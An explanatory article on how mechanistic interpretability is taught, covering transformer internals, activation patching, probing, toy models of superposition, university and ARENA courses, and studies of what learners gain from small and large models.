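# Toy models and small open transformers in the teaching of interpretability

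## Transformers, interventions and the models students work on

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network computes its outputs, through its weights and its internal activations, which are the intermediate values it computes from an input. Most current work concerns transformers, the architecture behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Courses usually begin with networks small enough to analyze in detail, such as a toy network with five inputs, a transformer that only adds two numbers, another that continues games of Othello, or the smallest of OpenAI's GPT-2 models.

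Small networks take little compute to run, and for some of them researchers have a list of the features the network actually learned. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) measures exactly how far a toy network packs overlapping features together. This measurement requires such a list, so it could not have been made in a real model like GPT-2, for which nobody has one.

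### One prompt, start to finish

A language model that has learned where the Eiffel Tower is should continue the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". This account follows *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) and covers the decoder-only transformer, the GPT-like kind that produces text one piece at a time.

A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which may be whole words or fragments. The cuts differ between models, which matters when someone has to line up two prompts. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), which describes a browser tool for showing beginners the inside of a language model, reports that Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct needs four tokens for "Colosseum".

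Each token then picks out one row of the embedding matrix, a table with a list of $d$ numbers for every token in the vocabulary ($d$ is 768 in GPT-2 small). That list is the starting value of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position. Every layer reads the stream and adds something to it, first through attention heads and then through a multilayer perceptron, or MLP. Writing $h_\ell$ for the stream after layer $\ell$:

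$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Every step is an addition, so the vector that leaves the last layer equals the original embedding plus everything that the heads and MLPs wrote along the way. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a long survey of the field, treat this additive view as central, since it lets a researcher split a computation into contributions from separate components. (The equations leave out layer normalisation, which rescales the stream before each block. For a fixed input, researchers fold most of it into the neighbouring weights and treat the rest as a scale factor.)

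Information moves between positions only through attention. An attention head computes a query vector from the stream at the current position, and key and value vectors from only that position and the earlier ones. It takes the dot product of the query with each key, divides by the square root of the head's dimension, and applies a softmax, which turns the results into positive weights that sum to one. The head then averages the values using those weights, multiplies the average by an output matrix, and adds the result to the stream. Ferrando and colleagues regroup the matrices into a query-key product, which determines which positions the head attends to, and a value-output product, which determines what it copies from them. In the Eiffel Tower prompt, attention is how information about the tower can reach the word "in", where the model has to produce its answer.

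The MLP works on each position separately. It multiplies the stream by one matrix to get a wider vector, applies a nonlinear function to every entry, and multiplies by a second matrix to get back to the original width. The entries after the nonlinear step are the neurons. A neuron can be thought of as a pattern detector with a fixed vector attached. The better the pattern matches, the more of that vector goes into the stream. Roughly, attention moves information between positions, and MLPs transform it or look up facts.

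At the end, the unembedding matrix turns the final vector into one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and another softmax turns the logits into probabilities. The model does this at every position, so it also makes predictions after "The" and after "Eiffel". In a workshop that Lincroft and colleagues ran, this confused thirteen philosophy graduate students enough that an unplanned discussion of it took up much of the session. To get a second word, the software appends the first one to the prompt and runs the whole model again.

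### Features and circuits

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents. Neel Nanda's *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*, a reference for newcomers, gives the example of a token being the last one in the phrase "Eiffel Tower", and describes the idea as fuzzy. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions. The first, "any function of the input", is too broad because an arbitrary mixture of cat and car would qualify. The second, "any property humans can understand", would exclude a chemical structure that a protein-folding model might discover but no chemist has described. They tentatively chose the third, a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, and acknowledged that this is slightly circular.

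In practice, most researchers also assume that a feature corresponds to a direction in activation space, and that the length of the activation along that direction gives the feature's strength. Barez and colleagues regard this as a useful approximation with known counterexamples. They also require that strengthening or suppressing the feature should change the related behaviour, a causal condition that the older definitions lack. Networks may also represent more features than they have dimensions by letting directions overlap. This is called superposition, and it would explain why one neuron often responds to several unrelated things.

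A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections said to carry out a particular behaviour. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives a simple invented example in which a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination by raising the logit for "Prize", and no other component matters. Real circuits are much messier. They are also hypotheses, and most work in the field goes into testing them.

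### Four operations

Ablation removes or neutralises a component to see how the output changes. The simplest version sets an activation to zero, but zero has no special meaning inside a network, so many researchers substitute the component's average over a dataset. Either method can remove several kinds of information at once. When a model reads "The Colosseum is in", its activations represent the landmark, that the sentence is in English and that it concerns a location. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that damage to any of these could spoil the answer, and ablation does not show which one was responsible.

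Activation patching replaces an activation in one run with its value from another, and asks which components carry the difference between the two inputs. With "The Louvre is in" as the second prompt, a patch tracks the landmark. With an Italian translation of the Colosseum sentence, it tracks the language. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, use the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum, and the experiment takes three forward passes:

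1. Run the model on the clean prompt, "The Eiffel Tower is in", and save its activations.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt, "The Colosseum is in", and record the output, which should favour "Rome".
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite one component's activation with the saved value from the first run.

If the third run moves towards "Paris", the patched activation matters for the answer. To put a number on the movement, subtract the logit for "Rome" from the logit for "Paris" in each run, call the result LD, and compute

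$$\frac{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{patched}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{clean}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

A value of 0 means the patch did nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the clean behaviour. If, for example, the logit difference is +4 in the clean run, −4 in the corrupted run and +2 in the patched run, the score is 6/8, or 0.75. A researcher repeats the third pass for every head or layer of interest and plots the scores. The two landmark names must have the same number of tokens so that the later words line up.

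The choice of corrupted prompt can change the conclusion. Some earlier studies corrupted the clean prompt by adding random noise to the embeddings of its subject. When Zhang and Nanda did this in GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2, patching groups of neighbouring MLP layers gave a clear peak around layer 16, apparently marking where the model recalls facts. When they swapped the subject for another landmark, the peak almost disappeared. Across their settings, the peak was two to five times higher with noise. They suspect that noise pushes the model into states that never occur on real text, and they recommend swapping, though they do not call the noise results illusory. On some arithmetic tasks in another model, swapping gave clearer results than noise.

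Direct logit attribution asks which components raise the answer's score by their own output. The final vector is a sum and the unembedding is linear, so the logit for "Paris" is a sum too, with one term for each component. For component $c$, which writes the vector $f^c(x)$ at the last position, the term is

$$f^c(x)\cdot W_U[:,\text{Paris}]$$

where $W_U[:,\text{Paris}]$ is the column of the unembedding matrix that belongs to "Paris". Adding a constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a contribution to the gap between "Paris" and "Rome" means more than a contribution to "Paris" alone. The method needs one ordinary run and no intervention. Its blind spot is anything indirect. An early head that fetches "Eiffel Tower" for a later MLP may score close to zero even though the answer would collapse without it.

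A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to read a property from a network's activations. In the landmark example, the researcher would run the model on many landmarks, save the residual stream at one layer, and fit a linear classifier to tell French landmarks from Italian ones. Testing the classifier on held-out landmarks tests whether the property can be decoded at that layer. A powerful enough probe may learn the task by itself, so the survey by Barez and colleagues recommends training the same probe on random labels as a control and subtracting its accuracy from the accuracy on the real labels.

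### Present, used, complete

A successful probe is evidence that information is present in a model's activations, but the model may not use it. Activations contain leftovers from earlier processing that no later layer reads, and a probe can also detect something that only correlates with the property being tested, such as word frequency.

Showing that a model uses information requires an intervention. Lincroft and colleagues give an example in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, with the prompts lengthened to end in "is in the city of". They took the residual stream at "Tower" after layer 20 and applied the unembedding matrix early, a readout known as the logit lens. "France" ranked first and "Paris" third, which is evidence only that the information was present. They then copied that one vector onto the last fragment of "Colosseum" at the same layer, and the model's answer changed from "Rome" to "Paris".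 This shows that the vector affects the answer for this pair of prompts, but not whether the information is also stored elsewhere or whether the same layer would matter for another pair.

"Used" can mean two things, and the direction of the patch determines which one an experiment tests. Copying clean activations into a corrupted run (denoising) tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying corrupted activations into a clean run (noising) tests whether it is necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda apply both to their imaginary Nobel circuit, using random words as the corrupted prompt. Noising identifies the head, the neuron and both word embeddings, because breaking any of them stops the model from predicting "Prize". Denoising identifies only the neuron, because restoring the head doesn't help when "Peace" is still missing.

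When two components can each do the same job, however, noising misses both, because breaking only one doesn't change the output. Language models contain such backups. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which the rest of the network made up for about 70% of the contribution lost to an ablation, so the component's effect was still visible but much smaller than its original contribution.

Completeness is the hardest claim to support, and a high patching score does not establish it. Copying the entire final residual stream at the last position from the clean run makes the model answer "Paris" every time, but does not show how the model computes that answer. A fairer test keeps the proposed circuit intact, replaces everything outside it with activations from corrupted prompts, and checks whether the behaviour persists across prompts that vary everything the hypothesis mentions. Barez and colleagues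 add a random set of components of the same size as a baseline. They report that a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variance in a behaviour, and that few circuits are sparse, necessary and sufficient at once. A circuit that passes may still contain unnecessary components, and the result holds only for the kind of prompt tested.

### The teaching models

The standard teaching models differ most in how much a student can know about them before analysing them. *Tracr* (2023) describes a compiler that turns human-readable code into the weights of a transformer, so the mechanism is fully known. Compiled models are less realistic, though, and nobody is likely to compile a complete language model this way. The toy network of Elhage and colleagues learns its weights, but from synthetic data whose features the experimenter chose. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*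 (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues knew exactly what task their transformer performed, modular addition, but had to work out its algorithm from the trained network. GPT-2 small and the Pythia models, a family that EleutherAI built for studying training, are ordinary language models, and students have no known mechanism to check their findings against.

| Model | Size | Training data | Known in advance | Used to teach |
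|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compiled transformers | Depends on the program | None | The whole mechanism | Checking a method against a known answer |
| Toy superposition network | 5 features in 2 dimensions, or 20 in 5 | Synthetic sparse vectors | The true features | How features share dimensions |
| One-layer modular-addition transformer | Width 128, 4 heads, 512 MLP neurons | 30% of the 113 × 113 possible pairs | The task, but not the algorithm | Recovering an algorithm from weights |
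| Othello-GPT | 8 layers, 8 heads per layer | Move sequences from Othello games | The rules and the true board after each move | Probing, and testing probes by intervention |
| Two-layer attention-only models | 2 layers, no MLPs | Ordinary text | The architecture only | Induction heads, which continue repeated sequences |
| GPT-2 small | 12 layers, 12 heads per layer, about 124 million parameters | Web pages | The architecture only | Finding circuits in a real language model |
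| Pythia | 70 million to 12 billion parameters | The Pile, a public text collection | The training data and their order | How mechanisms develop, using saved checkpoints |

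## How courses use small models, and what is known about what students learn

Current courses differ widely in how much time they give these models. ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, is a full-time programme in London for people who want to work in AI safety, and it covers transformers and interpretability in one of its five weeks. Northeastern University (2026) spends a whole term on interpretability in Neural Mechanics, where teams of graduate students try to write a publishable paper. Stanford first taught its course, CS 221M, in spring 2026 and received more than 200 applications. Carcassi (2025), in *Mechanistic interpretability for uncovering world models*, planned a four-week course at the University of Amsterdam around a single small model. Saarland University's *Software Project* (2025) starts with one method per session, and students then do a long project of their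 own.

| Course | When | Order of work | What students produce |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARENA 8.0 | One week in June 2026 | Build a transformer, then study model internals through notebooks | A capstone project at the end of the programme |
| Neural Mechanics, Northeastern University | January to April 2026 | A new method most weeks, applied to the team's own question | A research paper |
| CS 221M, Stanford | March to June 2026 | Five weeks of lectures with notebooks, four of guest lectures, one of presentations | A re-implementation of one figure from a published paper |
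| Amsterdam, Carcassi | Four weeks in 2025/26 | One week of lectures and paper presentations, then group work | A presentation and about three pages of writing |
| Saarland University | October 2025 to March 2026 | Six methods, then an independent project | A short report and code |

ARENA's week covers induction heads, a circuit in GPT-2 small, superposition and sparse autoencoders. In 2026 ARENA added material on linear probes, activation oracles (language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations) and attribution graphs (maps of how internal features influence one another as a model produces an output). Networks trained on toy tasks are still available, but mostly as extras. BlueDot's *Unit 2*, an online course unit built on ARENA's topics, has two core parts, building a transformer and finding induction heads. Modular addition, superposition, Othello-GPT and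 a network that checks whether brackets balance are all optional.

Several participants in ARENA 8.0, a full-time programme, said they or others had time to get only about halfway through the week's material. One asked whether the programme should put less emphasis on mechanistic interpretability, given changing priorities in the industry.

Northeastern University's course starts with a much larger model. In *Week 1*, students apply the logit lens to a model such as Llama-2 while it translates from French to Chinese, and they look for English words in the middle layers. They then design experiments to test whether the model uses English as an intermediate step or the unembedding matrix is simply biased towards English tokens. By *Week 3*, they are building a test dataset for their own concept. The sample code loads Llama-3.2-1B, but teams try several models before choosing one.

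The course covers circuits only in week 8, after steering, patching, probes and several other methods, and lists the work on modular addition as a reading for week 9. This order suits a research course, because a team that wants to know how a model represents a concept from law or linguistics first needs evidence that the model handles the concept at all. *Do LLMs Know What a Pun Is?*, a worked example made for the course, follows the same order, from building datasets and choosing models to isolating internal representations. Outside the timetable, Bau Lab, the research group that mentors the teams, uses toy networks in *Mech Interp Puzzles*, a series of monthly challenges to reverse-engineer a small trained network. One network counts the distinct symbols in a sequence of ten, and another finds the largest number in a list.

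Stanford's *CS 221M Mechanistic Interpretability Syllabus* assigns 75% of the grade to a project in which students reproduce one key figure from a paper and explain it. The standard is whether a classmate could follow the code and get the gist of the paper. The project resembles ARENA's exercises, except that students write the walk-through themselves.

In the Amsterdam course, each group applies a different set of existing tools, such as sparse autoencoders or activation patching, to the same model, and the groups compare their findings at a closing fair. Carcassi wanted a model that everyone could run, trained on a small, well-defined world such as mazes, so that people would have some idea in advance of what the weights might contain. Comparing findings gives students a check that most courses lack. If two groups give incompatible accounts of how the model solves mazes, at least one account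 needs more work. Agreement would be weaker evidence, because every group knows how mazes work and may look for the same thing.

### From a paper to an exercise

Many of ARENA's exercises are guided replications of research papers. In July 2024, ARENA's founder, Callum McDougall, described the process for developing them, which starts with working code. The superposition exercises were developed from Anthropic's notebook, and those on indirect object identification, where GPT-2 small predicts which person in a sentence receives something, from a demonstration by Neel Nanda.

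The second step is to reproduce the main results, which took McDougall one intense weekend for each of these exercise sets. During the replication, McDougall writes explanations of anything confusing, at first only for private use. These notes later become the text that students read, and the places where the replication was difficult become hints.

The next task is to split the work into steps that each test one idea. Path patching, a form of activation patching that follows an effect along a chosen route through the network, has many variants, some of them complicated. McDougall put the simplest first, which follows the route from a component straight to the final residual stream. In Anthropic's superposition notebook, a plotting function contained the code for measuring how much of a dimension each feature gets. This calculation became a separate exercise because the concept is worth understanding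 and students can write the code themselves. Each section should end with a satisfying result, ideally a plot or some output from a language model, because passing an automated test is less rewarding.

When choosing papers, McDougall prefers active research areas, topics that teach both theory and coding, and experiments that need little computing power. McDougall left out causal tracing, an intervention method, because it was no longer a particularly active area and implementing it takes a lot of careful work for few new ideas. The bracket checker would have been the obvious model to use, but the published analysis of it is long and depends heavily on that network's particular features.

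These are sensible criteria for keeping students motivated. They also mean that students mostly study results that someone has already reproduced, on models that need little compute, although newer ARENA material includes an experiment designed to fail.

AI coding assistants have changed how students do the exercises. ARENA used to recommend working without them, because writing out the matrix multiplications in attention teaches people how attention works. In 2026 McDougall leaned towards recommending that more people use language models to get through the material faster and do only the exercises that seem worthwhile. Students who finish the same notebook may therefore have practised quite different things.

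### What ARENA's participants report

ARENA asks participants to rate themselves before the first day and again on the last, from 1 (complete beginner) to 10 (complete expert). In ARENA 8.0, which 26 people completed, average confidence rose from 4.3 to 7.9 for identifying circuits and from 6.6 to 9.2 for building a one-layer transformer from scratch, for which 16 people gave themselves a 10. The rating for mechanistic interpretability as a whole rose from 3.7 to about 6.4. The previous round, ARENA 7.0, had 29 participants and slightly larger gains, from 4.2 to 8.7 for circuits and from 3.7 to 7.0 for mechanistic interpretability as a whole.

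Participants very likely learned something from a week of full-time practice with teaching assistants in the room, but it is harder to determine how much. The surveys measure confidence and don't test whether participants can find a circuit. There is also no comparison group. ARENA 8.0 chose its participants from 571 applicants, and people that motivated would probably have learned something in the same five weeks anyway. Participants estimated that learning the interpretability material to the same level alone would have taken 2.4 weeks, down from 3.2 in the previous round, but these estimates are guesses.

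The interpretability week ended on 5 June, but participants didn't take the final survey until 26 June. In between, they spent weeks on reinforcement learning and model evaluations and did a capstone project, so their ratings also reflect anything they learned or forgot during that time.

People may also use the rating scale differently as they learn. Someone who has never seen a circuit analysis can't easily judge how far they are from being able to do one. ARENA tried to account for this by asking participants at the end how accurate their first ratings had been. In the 2026 summer round, most thought their ratings had been broadly right, a significant minority thought they had been too low, and two participants thought they had been too high. In the ARENA 7.0 survey, the three answers were about equally common. These answers are useful, but they are also self-assessments. They also can't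 explain why the later group finished with lower confidence in circuits. The material may have been harder, or the participants may have judged themselves more strictly.

Northeastern has invited its students to join a study of the course's learning outcomes, which could eventually provide something firmer.

### GPT-2 small in a browser

Better-controlled evidence comes from short sessions with beginners, a very different population from ARENA's. *Transformer Explainer* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2024) presents a web page that runs GPT-2 small on the visitor's own computer. Visitors type text, watch an animation of it moving through the model, and change settings such as temperature, which controls how random the next word is. The designers chose GPT-2 because it is well known, fast, and similar in architecture to more advanced models.

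To test the tool, Cho and colleagues randomly assigned people with little knowledge of generative AI to learn from the tool, a blog post or a video series. They excluded 38 people who failed attention checks or barely used the material, which left 90 participants. Everyone could study for up to 45 minutes and then took a seven-question multiple-choice quiz without notes. The tool group answered 73.3% of the questions correctly, significantly more than either other group.

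The video group's self-ratings are at least as interesting. These participants rated their own understanding about as highly as the tool group did, but their quiz scores were no better than those of the blog readers. One of them reported a good understanding and then could not remember the details when the quiz came. A smooth explanation can evidently leave people more confident than they should be, which is a reason for caution about ARENA's numbers. (ARENA's participants write code all day, so the problem may well be smaller there.)

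The tool group did relatively badly on the MLP, the only topic without its own interactive element on the page. This fits the idea that manipulating a component helps people understand it, but the quiz had only one question on the MLP, and the topic may be harder than the others.

### PatchLens and a 70-billion-parameter model

PatchLens, the browser tool used for the Eiffel Tower patching example, lets beginners run the logit lens and activation patching on much larger models. In the workshop that preceded it, thirteen philosophy students used a coding notebook to apply the logit lens to Llama-3.1-8B. Ten finished, and nine of those found signs of potentially interesting behaviour on their own prompts. One student, looking for gender stereotypes, gave the model pairs such as "king: queen" and "actor: actress" and then "pilot:". Several intermediate layers ranked "steward" highly, but the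 model's final prediction was "co", presumably the start of "copilot".

The students could not get from one intriguing prompt to a general claim. One produced too many graphs to read. Most were unfamiliar with heatmaps, the usual way of displaying logit lens results. Several wanted to intervene on the model to check whether it used what the lens had shown them. Confidence in explaining how language models produce text rose for some students and fell for others, who had started out the most confident. Lincroft and colleagues interpret the drop as recalibration, since the students whose confidence fell were making competent observations.

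Ten more philosophy students piloted the finished interface, with only moderate success. Nine of them filled in a standard usability questionnaire, and the average score was 51.9, below the benchmark of 68 for acceptable usability. The designers then added more guidance to the tool.

In the main study, Lincroft and colleagues randomly assigned beginners to use PatchLens or Transformer Explainer and analysed results from 61 of them. The PatchLens group worked with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, while the Transformer Explainer group worked with GPT-2 small.

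| Measure | PatchLens (32 people) | Transformer Explainer (29 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge questions correct, out of 13 | 7.44 | 8.66 |
| Average self-rated understanding, out of 5 | 3.45 | 3.30 |
| People who wrote at least one prompt from scratch | 21 | 1 |
| Median mental demand, from 0 to 10 | 7 | 8 |

The knowledge result is inconclusive. The PatchLens group scored 1.22 questions lower than the Transformer Explainer group, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.78 lower to 0.34 higher. The study could reliably detect only differences of about 2.2 questions or more, so it doesn't rule out a meaningful advantage for Transformer Explainer. A PatchLens advantage of more than about a third of a question doesn't fit the data. One question used the term "weights", which only Transformer Explainer teaches, and removing it shrinks the gap to 0.91. The Transformer Explainer group was also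 more interested in learning about AI at the start. As in the video experiment, self-ratings didn't match the scores, since the PatchLens group rated itself slightly higher.

The difference in prompt-writing is very large, but part of it comes from the design of the tools. PatchLens shows nothing until the user runs a prompt, and each unit of its tutorial includes a suggestion to try one of their own. Transformer Explainer opens with a sentence already in place, and nine people never ran anything. Still, the PatchLens users often wrote thoughtful prompts. The tutorial includes the prompt "Earlier I told you my favorite color. My favorite color is", which demonstrates that the model has no access to anything the user said outside the prompt. One participant replaced the colour with a kind of pet, and also asked the model for a mother's name it had supposedly been given the day before. Another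 told the model a favourite colour and then asked what it was. Lincroft and colleagues conclude that learners reuse the kinds of question they have been shown. If that holds for longer courses, the examples in a notebook will shape what students investigate later.

The two groups also described different difficulties. About 45% of Transformer Explainer users mentioned jargon or missing background knowledge, compared with 10% of PatchLens users, who more often had trouble operating the interface. These figures are suggestive at best, because they come from brief written comments and the two people who coded the comments initially agreed only moderately.

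This is the closest thing to a comparison between learning on a small model and learning on a large one, but the tools also differ in their explanations, exercises and vocabulary. Even if one group had clearly done better, the result would not show whether the model's size contributed.

### Training a tiny model as homework

Students can also learn by training a model themselves. Pope and Tedre (2026), in *Turning Language Model Training from Black Box into a Sandbox*, tested the Little Language Machine, a browser tool that trains transformers of a few million parameters on an ordinary laptop. A student picks a training text, such as children's stories or Shakespeare, and watches the output change from random characters to increasingly coherent text, usually within minutes.

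Students used the tool for homework in a compulsory first-year computing course at a Finnish university. Before and after the homework, 162 students explained in their own words why language models sometimes produce incorrect or strange text. The share who pointed to the training data rose from 13% to 38%. Mentions of misconceptions, such as the belief that a model fails to search the web properly or mistranslates from English into Finnish, fell from 37 to 10.

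There was no control group here either, and answering the same question twice may prompt people to think harder or look something up. But the change was large, the course had not yet covered machine learning, and the students had to write their own explanations, which is harder than rating their confidence.

In their new explanations, students often wrote that the training data was too small or the training too short. This explains the errors of a model trained on Shakespeare for ten minutes, but it less completely explains those of a commercial assistant, which still makes things up after training on an enormous amount of text. Pope and Tedre grouped answers by the type of explanation and did not test whether students could tell which errors in a large model come from which cause. Some students may have replaced a misconception with an explanation that is correct for small models but incomplete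 for large ones.

### Does skill on small models transfer to large ones?

None of these studies measures whether interpretability skills learned on a small model carry over to a larger one. Cho and colleagues measured understanding straight after a single session and acknowledge that they did not measure long-term retention or transfer. Lincroft and colleagues also acknowledge that they did not measure retention or transfer to the assistants people use every day. ARENA asks participants how confident they are in identifying circuits but does not test whether they can do so on any model.

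Lincroft and colleagues cite conflicting results on whether learning how language models work makes people better at using them. In one study, a short lesson on how a model works and its limitations did not stop people from accepting wrong recommendations, and it made them ignore correct ones more often. In another, a two-hour workshop made students better at rephrasing questions and judging the answers.

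In the first week of Northeastern's course, students repeat an experiment on models of different sizes to see at what scale a model starts to complete puns. This tests whether a finding transfers between models, but a student's skill can transfer even when a finding doesn't. To test the skill, a course could teach one group on toy networks and another on a mid-sized language model for the same number of hours, then ask both to explain an unfamiliar behaviour in a larger model. No answer key would exist, but an examiner could score each explanation by how well it predicts the effects of new ablations and patches.

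## Features and superposition in a toy model

In the toy network of Elhage and colleagues, the experimenter knows the features in advance because they are built into the data. Each input $x$ is a list of $n$ numbers, and each number is the strength of one feature. A feature might be a floppy ear in a vision model or a reference to a particular famous person in a language model. Any given feature is absent from most real inputs, so in the synthetic data $x_i$ is zero with probability $S$ (the sparsity) and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1.

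The network squeezes the $n$ numbers through a hidden layer with only $m$ dimensions and then tries to reconstruct them:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b)$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones alone. Column $W_i$ of the matrix is the direction that represents feature $i$ in the hidden layer. To read the feature back out, the network takes the dot product of $h$ with that same column and adds a bias. If two columns are orthogonal, their features don't affect each other. If they overlap, one active feature produces a false reading on the other, known as interference. Training minimises the squared error, weighted by an importance $I_i$ that the experimenter chooses for each feature:

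$$L = \sum_x \sum_i I_i\,(x_i - x'_i)^2$$

When $n$ is larger than $m$, the network can give $m$ features a dimension each and leave out the rest, or it can represent more than $m$ features with some interference between them. Elhage and colleagues trained the network with 20 features in 5 dimensions, each feature 0.7 times as important as the one before. With dense features, it learned only the five most important. As the features became sparser, it represented more of them by letting their directions overlap, first among the less important features and eventually among the most important ones too. A version without the final ReLU represented only the five most important features at every sparsity.

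### Why sparsity makes overlap cheap

Suppose five independent features are each active 5% of the time. About 77% of inputs then contain no active feature, 20% contain exactly one, and only 2% contain more than one. A network benefits from representing a feature whenever that feature is active, but the worst interference occurs only when overlapping features are active together.

Elhage and colleagues make this precise by splitting the loss according to how many features are active, where $L_k$ is the loss on inputs with $k$ active features. As $S$ approaches 1, $L_0$ and $L_1$ dominate. $L_0$ only penalises positive biases, so what the model learns depends almost entirely on inputs with a single active feature. For those inputs, the ReLU removes the error from negative interference. If an inactive feature's direction has a negative dot product with the active one, its output is negative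 before the ReLU and correctly zero afterwards. Without the ReLU, negative interference increases the loss as much as positive interference does, and overlap never reduces the loss.

The smallest example has two features in one dimension, with $W = [1, -1]$. The network reconstructs either feature perfectly when it is active alone. If both are fully active, they cancel and the network outputs zero. Elhage and colleagues varied sparsity and the second feature's importance, and found sharp boundaries between three outcomes: the network ignores the second feature, represents both features in the same dimension, or represents only the second.

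### The pentagon by hand

Now suppose a model represents five equally important features in two dimensions, using unit vectors 72 degrees apart and a bias of zero. The dot product of two unit vectors is the cosine of the angle between them, so each vector has a dot product of 1 with itself, $\cos 72° \approx 0.31$ with its two neighbours, and $\cos 144° \approx -0.81$ with the other two.

If only feature 1 is active, at full strength, the output before the ReLU is [1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31]. The ReLU removes the negative entries. What remains is correct except for two false readings of 0.31, and the squared error averaged over the five outputs is $2 \times 0.31^2 / 5 \approx 0.038$. (The loss above sums over features instead of averaging, which makes every error five times as large.)

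| Active features | Output | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | [1, 0.31, 0, 0, 0.31] | 0.038 |
| 1 and 2, neighbours | [1.31, 1.31, 0, 0, 0] | 0.038 |
| 1 and 3, not neighbours | [0.19, 0.62, 0.19, 0, 0] | 0.338 |
| All five | [0, 0, 0, 0, 0] | 1 |

In the third row, features 1 and 3 nearly cancel, and the strongest output belongs to feature 2, which lies between them but isn't active. When all five features are active, their vectors sum to zero and the network loses all information about the input.

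Whether the pentagon is a good arrangement depends on how often such inputs occur. An alternative network could store two features perfectly and output the best constant for the other three. If every feature is fully on 5% of the time and otherwise off, the pentagon's average error is about 0.012, compared with 0.029 for the alternative. If every feature is on half the time, the pentagon's error is higher, at 0.24 compared with 0.15.

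A negative bias can improve on this. If we lengthen the vectors until each one's product with itself is 1.45, and set every bias to −0.45, a single feature at full strength comes back as exactly [1, 0, 0, 0, 0]. However, any feature weaker than about 0.31 comes back as 0. In the paper's data, strengths vary between 0 and 1, and training produces a slight negative bias and vectors a little longer than 1.

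Students who train this network once may not get a pentagon. Models with two hidden dimensions are surprisingly hard to train with gradient descent, so Elhage and colleagues had to fit each one several times and keep the best result.

### How much of a dimension each feature gets

Feature dimensionality measures how much of the hidden space belongs to one feature. With $\hat W_i$ for the column $W_i$ rescaled to length 1,

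$$D_i = \frac{\lVert W_i \rVert^2}{\sum_j (\hat W_i \cdot W_j)^2}$$

The numerator is about 1 if the network represents the feature and 0 if it doesn't. The denominator adds up how strongly every feature, including $i$ itself, projects onto that direction. For the pentagon this gives

$$D_i = \frac{1}{1 + 2\cos^2 72° + 2\cos^2 144°} = \frac{1}{1 + 0.19 + 1.31} = \frac{2}{5}$$

Each of the five features has a dimensionality of 2/5, so together they use exactly the two available dimensions. Lengthening all the vectors equally doesn't change these values, so the features in a trained pentagon also have a dimensionality of 2/5. Most of the denominator comes from the two vectors farthest from the feature's own, whose interference is negative and is removed by the ReLU. Dimensionality therefore measures how crowded the features are, and two arrangements with the same dimensionality can have different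 errors.

In a larger network with 400 identical features and 30 dimensions, Elhage and colleagues found that the number of dimensions per feature clustered at particular fractions: 3/4 for tetrahedra, 2/3 for triangles, 1/2 for opposite pairs, 2/5 for pentagons and 3/8 for square antiprisms. They thought this geometry was probably at least partly a quirk of the toy model, and much less likely than superposition itself to carry over to real networks.

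### Giving the hidden layer its own nonlinearity

The two coordinates of $h$ have no individual meaning in the pentagon, because rotating all five vectors together leaves $W^\top W$, and therefore the network's behaviour, unchanged. Elhage and colleagues regard this hidden space as a possible analogue of the residual stream, which has no special axes either. An MLP layer does have special axes, because its nonlinear function is applied to each neuron separately.

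To study that case, they put a ReLU on the hidden layer as well, giving $h = \mathrm{ReLU}(Wx)$. Features then began to line up with neurons. With 10 features and 5 neurons, dense features gave monosemantic neurons, which respond to one feature each. As the features became sparser, more neurons became polysemantic, responding to several unrelated features, and some networks contained both kinds.

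Copying the input doesn't require a nonlinear hidden layer, though, and trained networks tend to bypass the nonlinearity. If the hidden neurons have biases, for example, training makes them positive, which pushes the neurons into the range where ReLU returns its input unchanged. So Elhage and colleagues switched to a task that needs the nonlinearity, computing the absolute value of every feature. Since $|x| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, an exact solution uses two neurons per feature, so 40 neurons could handle 20 features. Given 100 sparse features, a 40-neuron network learned to compute approximate absolute values for more than 40 of them.

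"Toy Models of Superposition" explains part of how a small network computes the absolute values of more features than it has neurons. One neuron might read feature $a$ with weight 2 and feature $b$ with weight −½, then write to their outputs with weights ½ and 2. When $a = 1$, the neuron's value is 2, which gives the correct 1 for $a$ but a false 4 for $b$. When $b = -1$, its value is ½, which gives the correct 1 for $b$ and a false reading of only ¼ for $a$. Nearly all of the interference therefore runs from $a$ to $b$, and a second neuron can suppress it by pushing $b$'s output down whenever $a$ is positive. If this makes the output negative, the final ReLU sets it to 0.

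Many neurons in this network had a large weight for one feature and small weights for others. Their strongest activations appear to have a single meaning, while their weaker ones appear mixed.

### What superposition isn't

Superposition and polysemantic neurons are easy to confuse, but either can occur without the other. When two neurons represent two features along orthogonal directions at 45 degrees to the neuron axes, both neurons respond to both features, but a linear readout still recovers each feature perfectly. The pentagon has features in superposition, but its hidden layer has no neurons that could be polysemantic.

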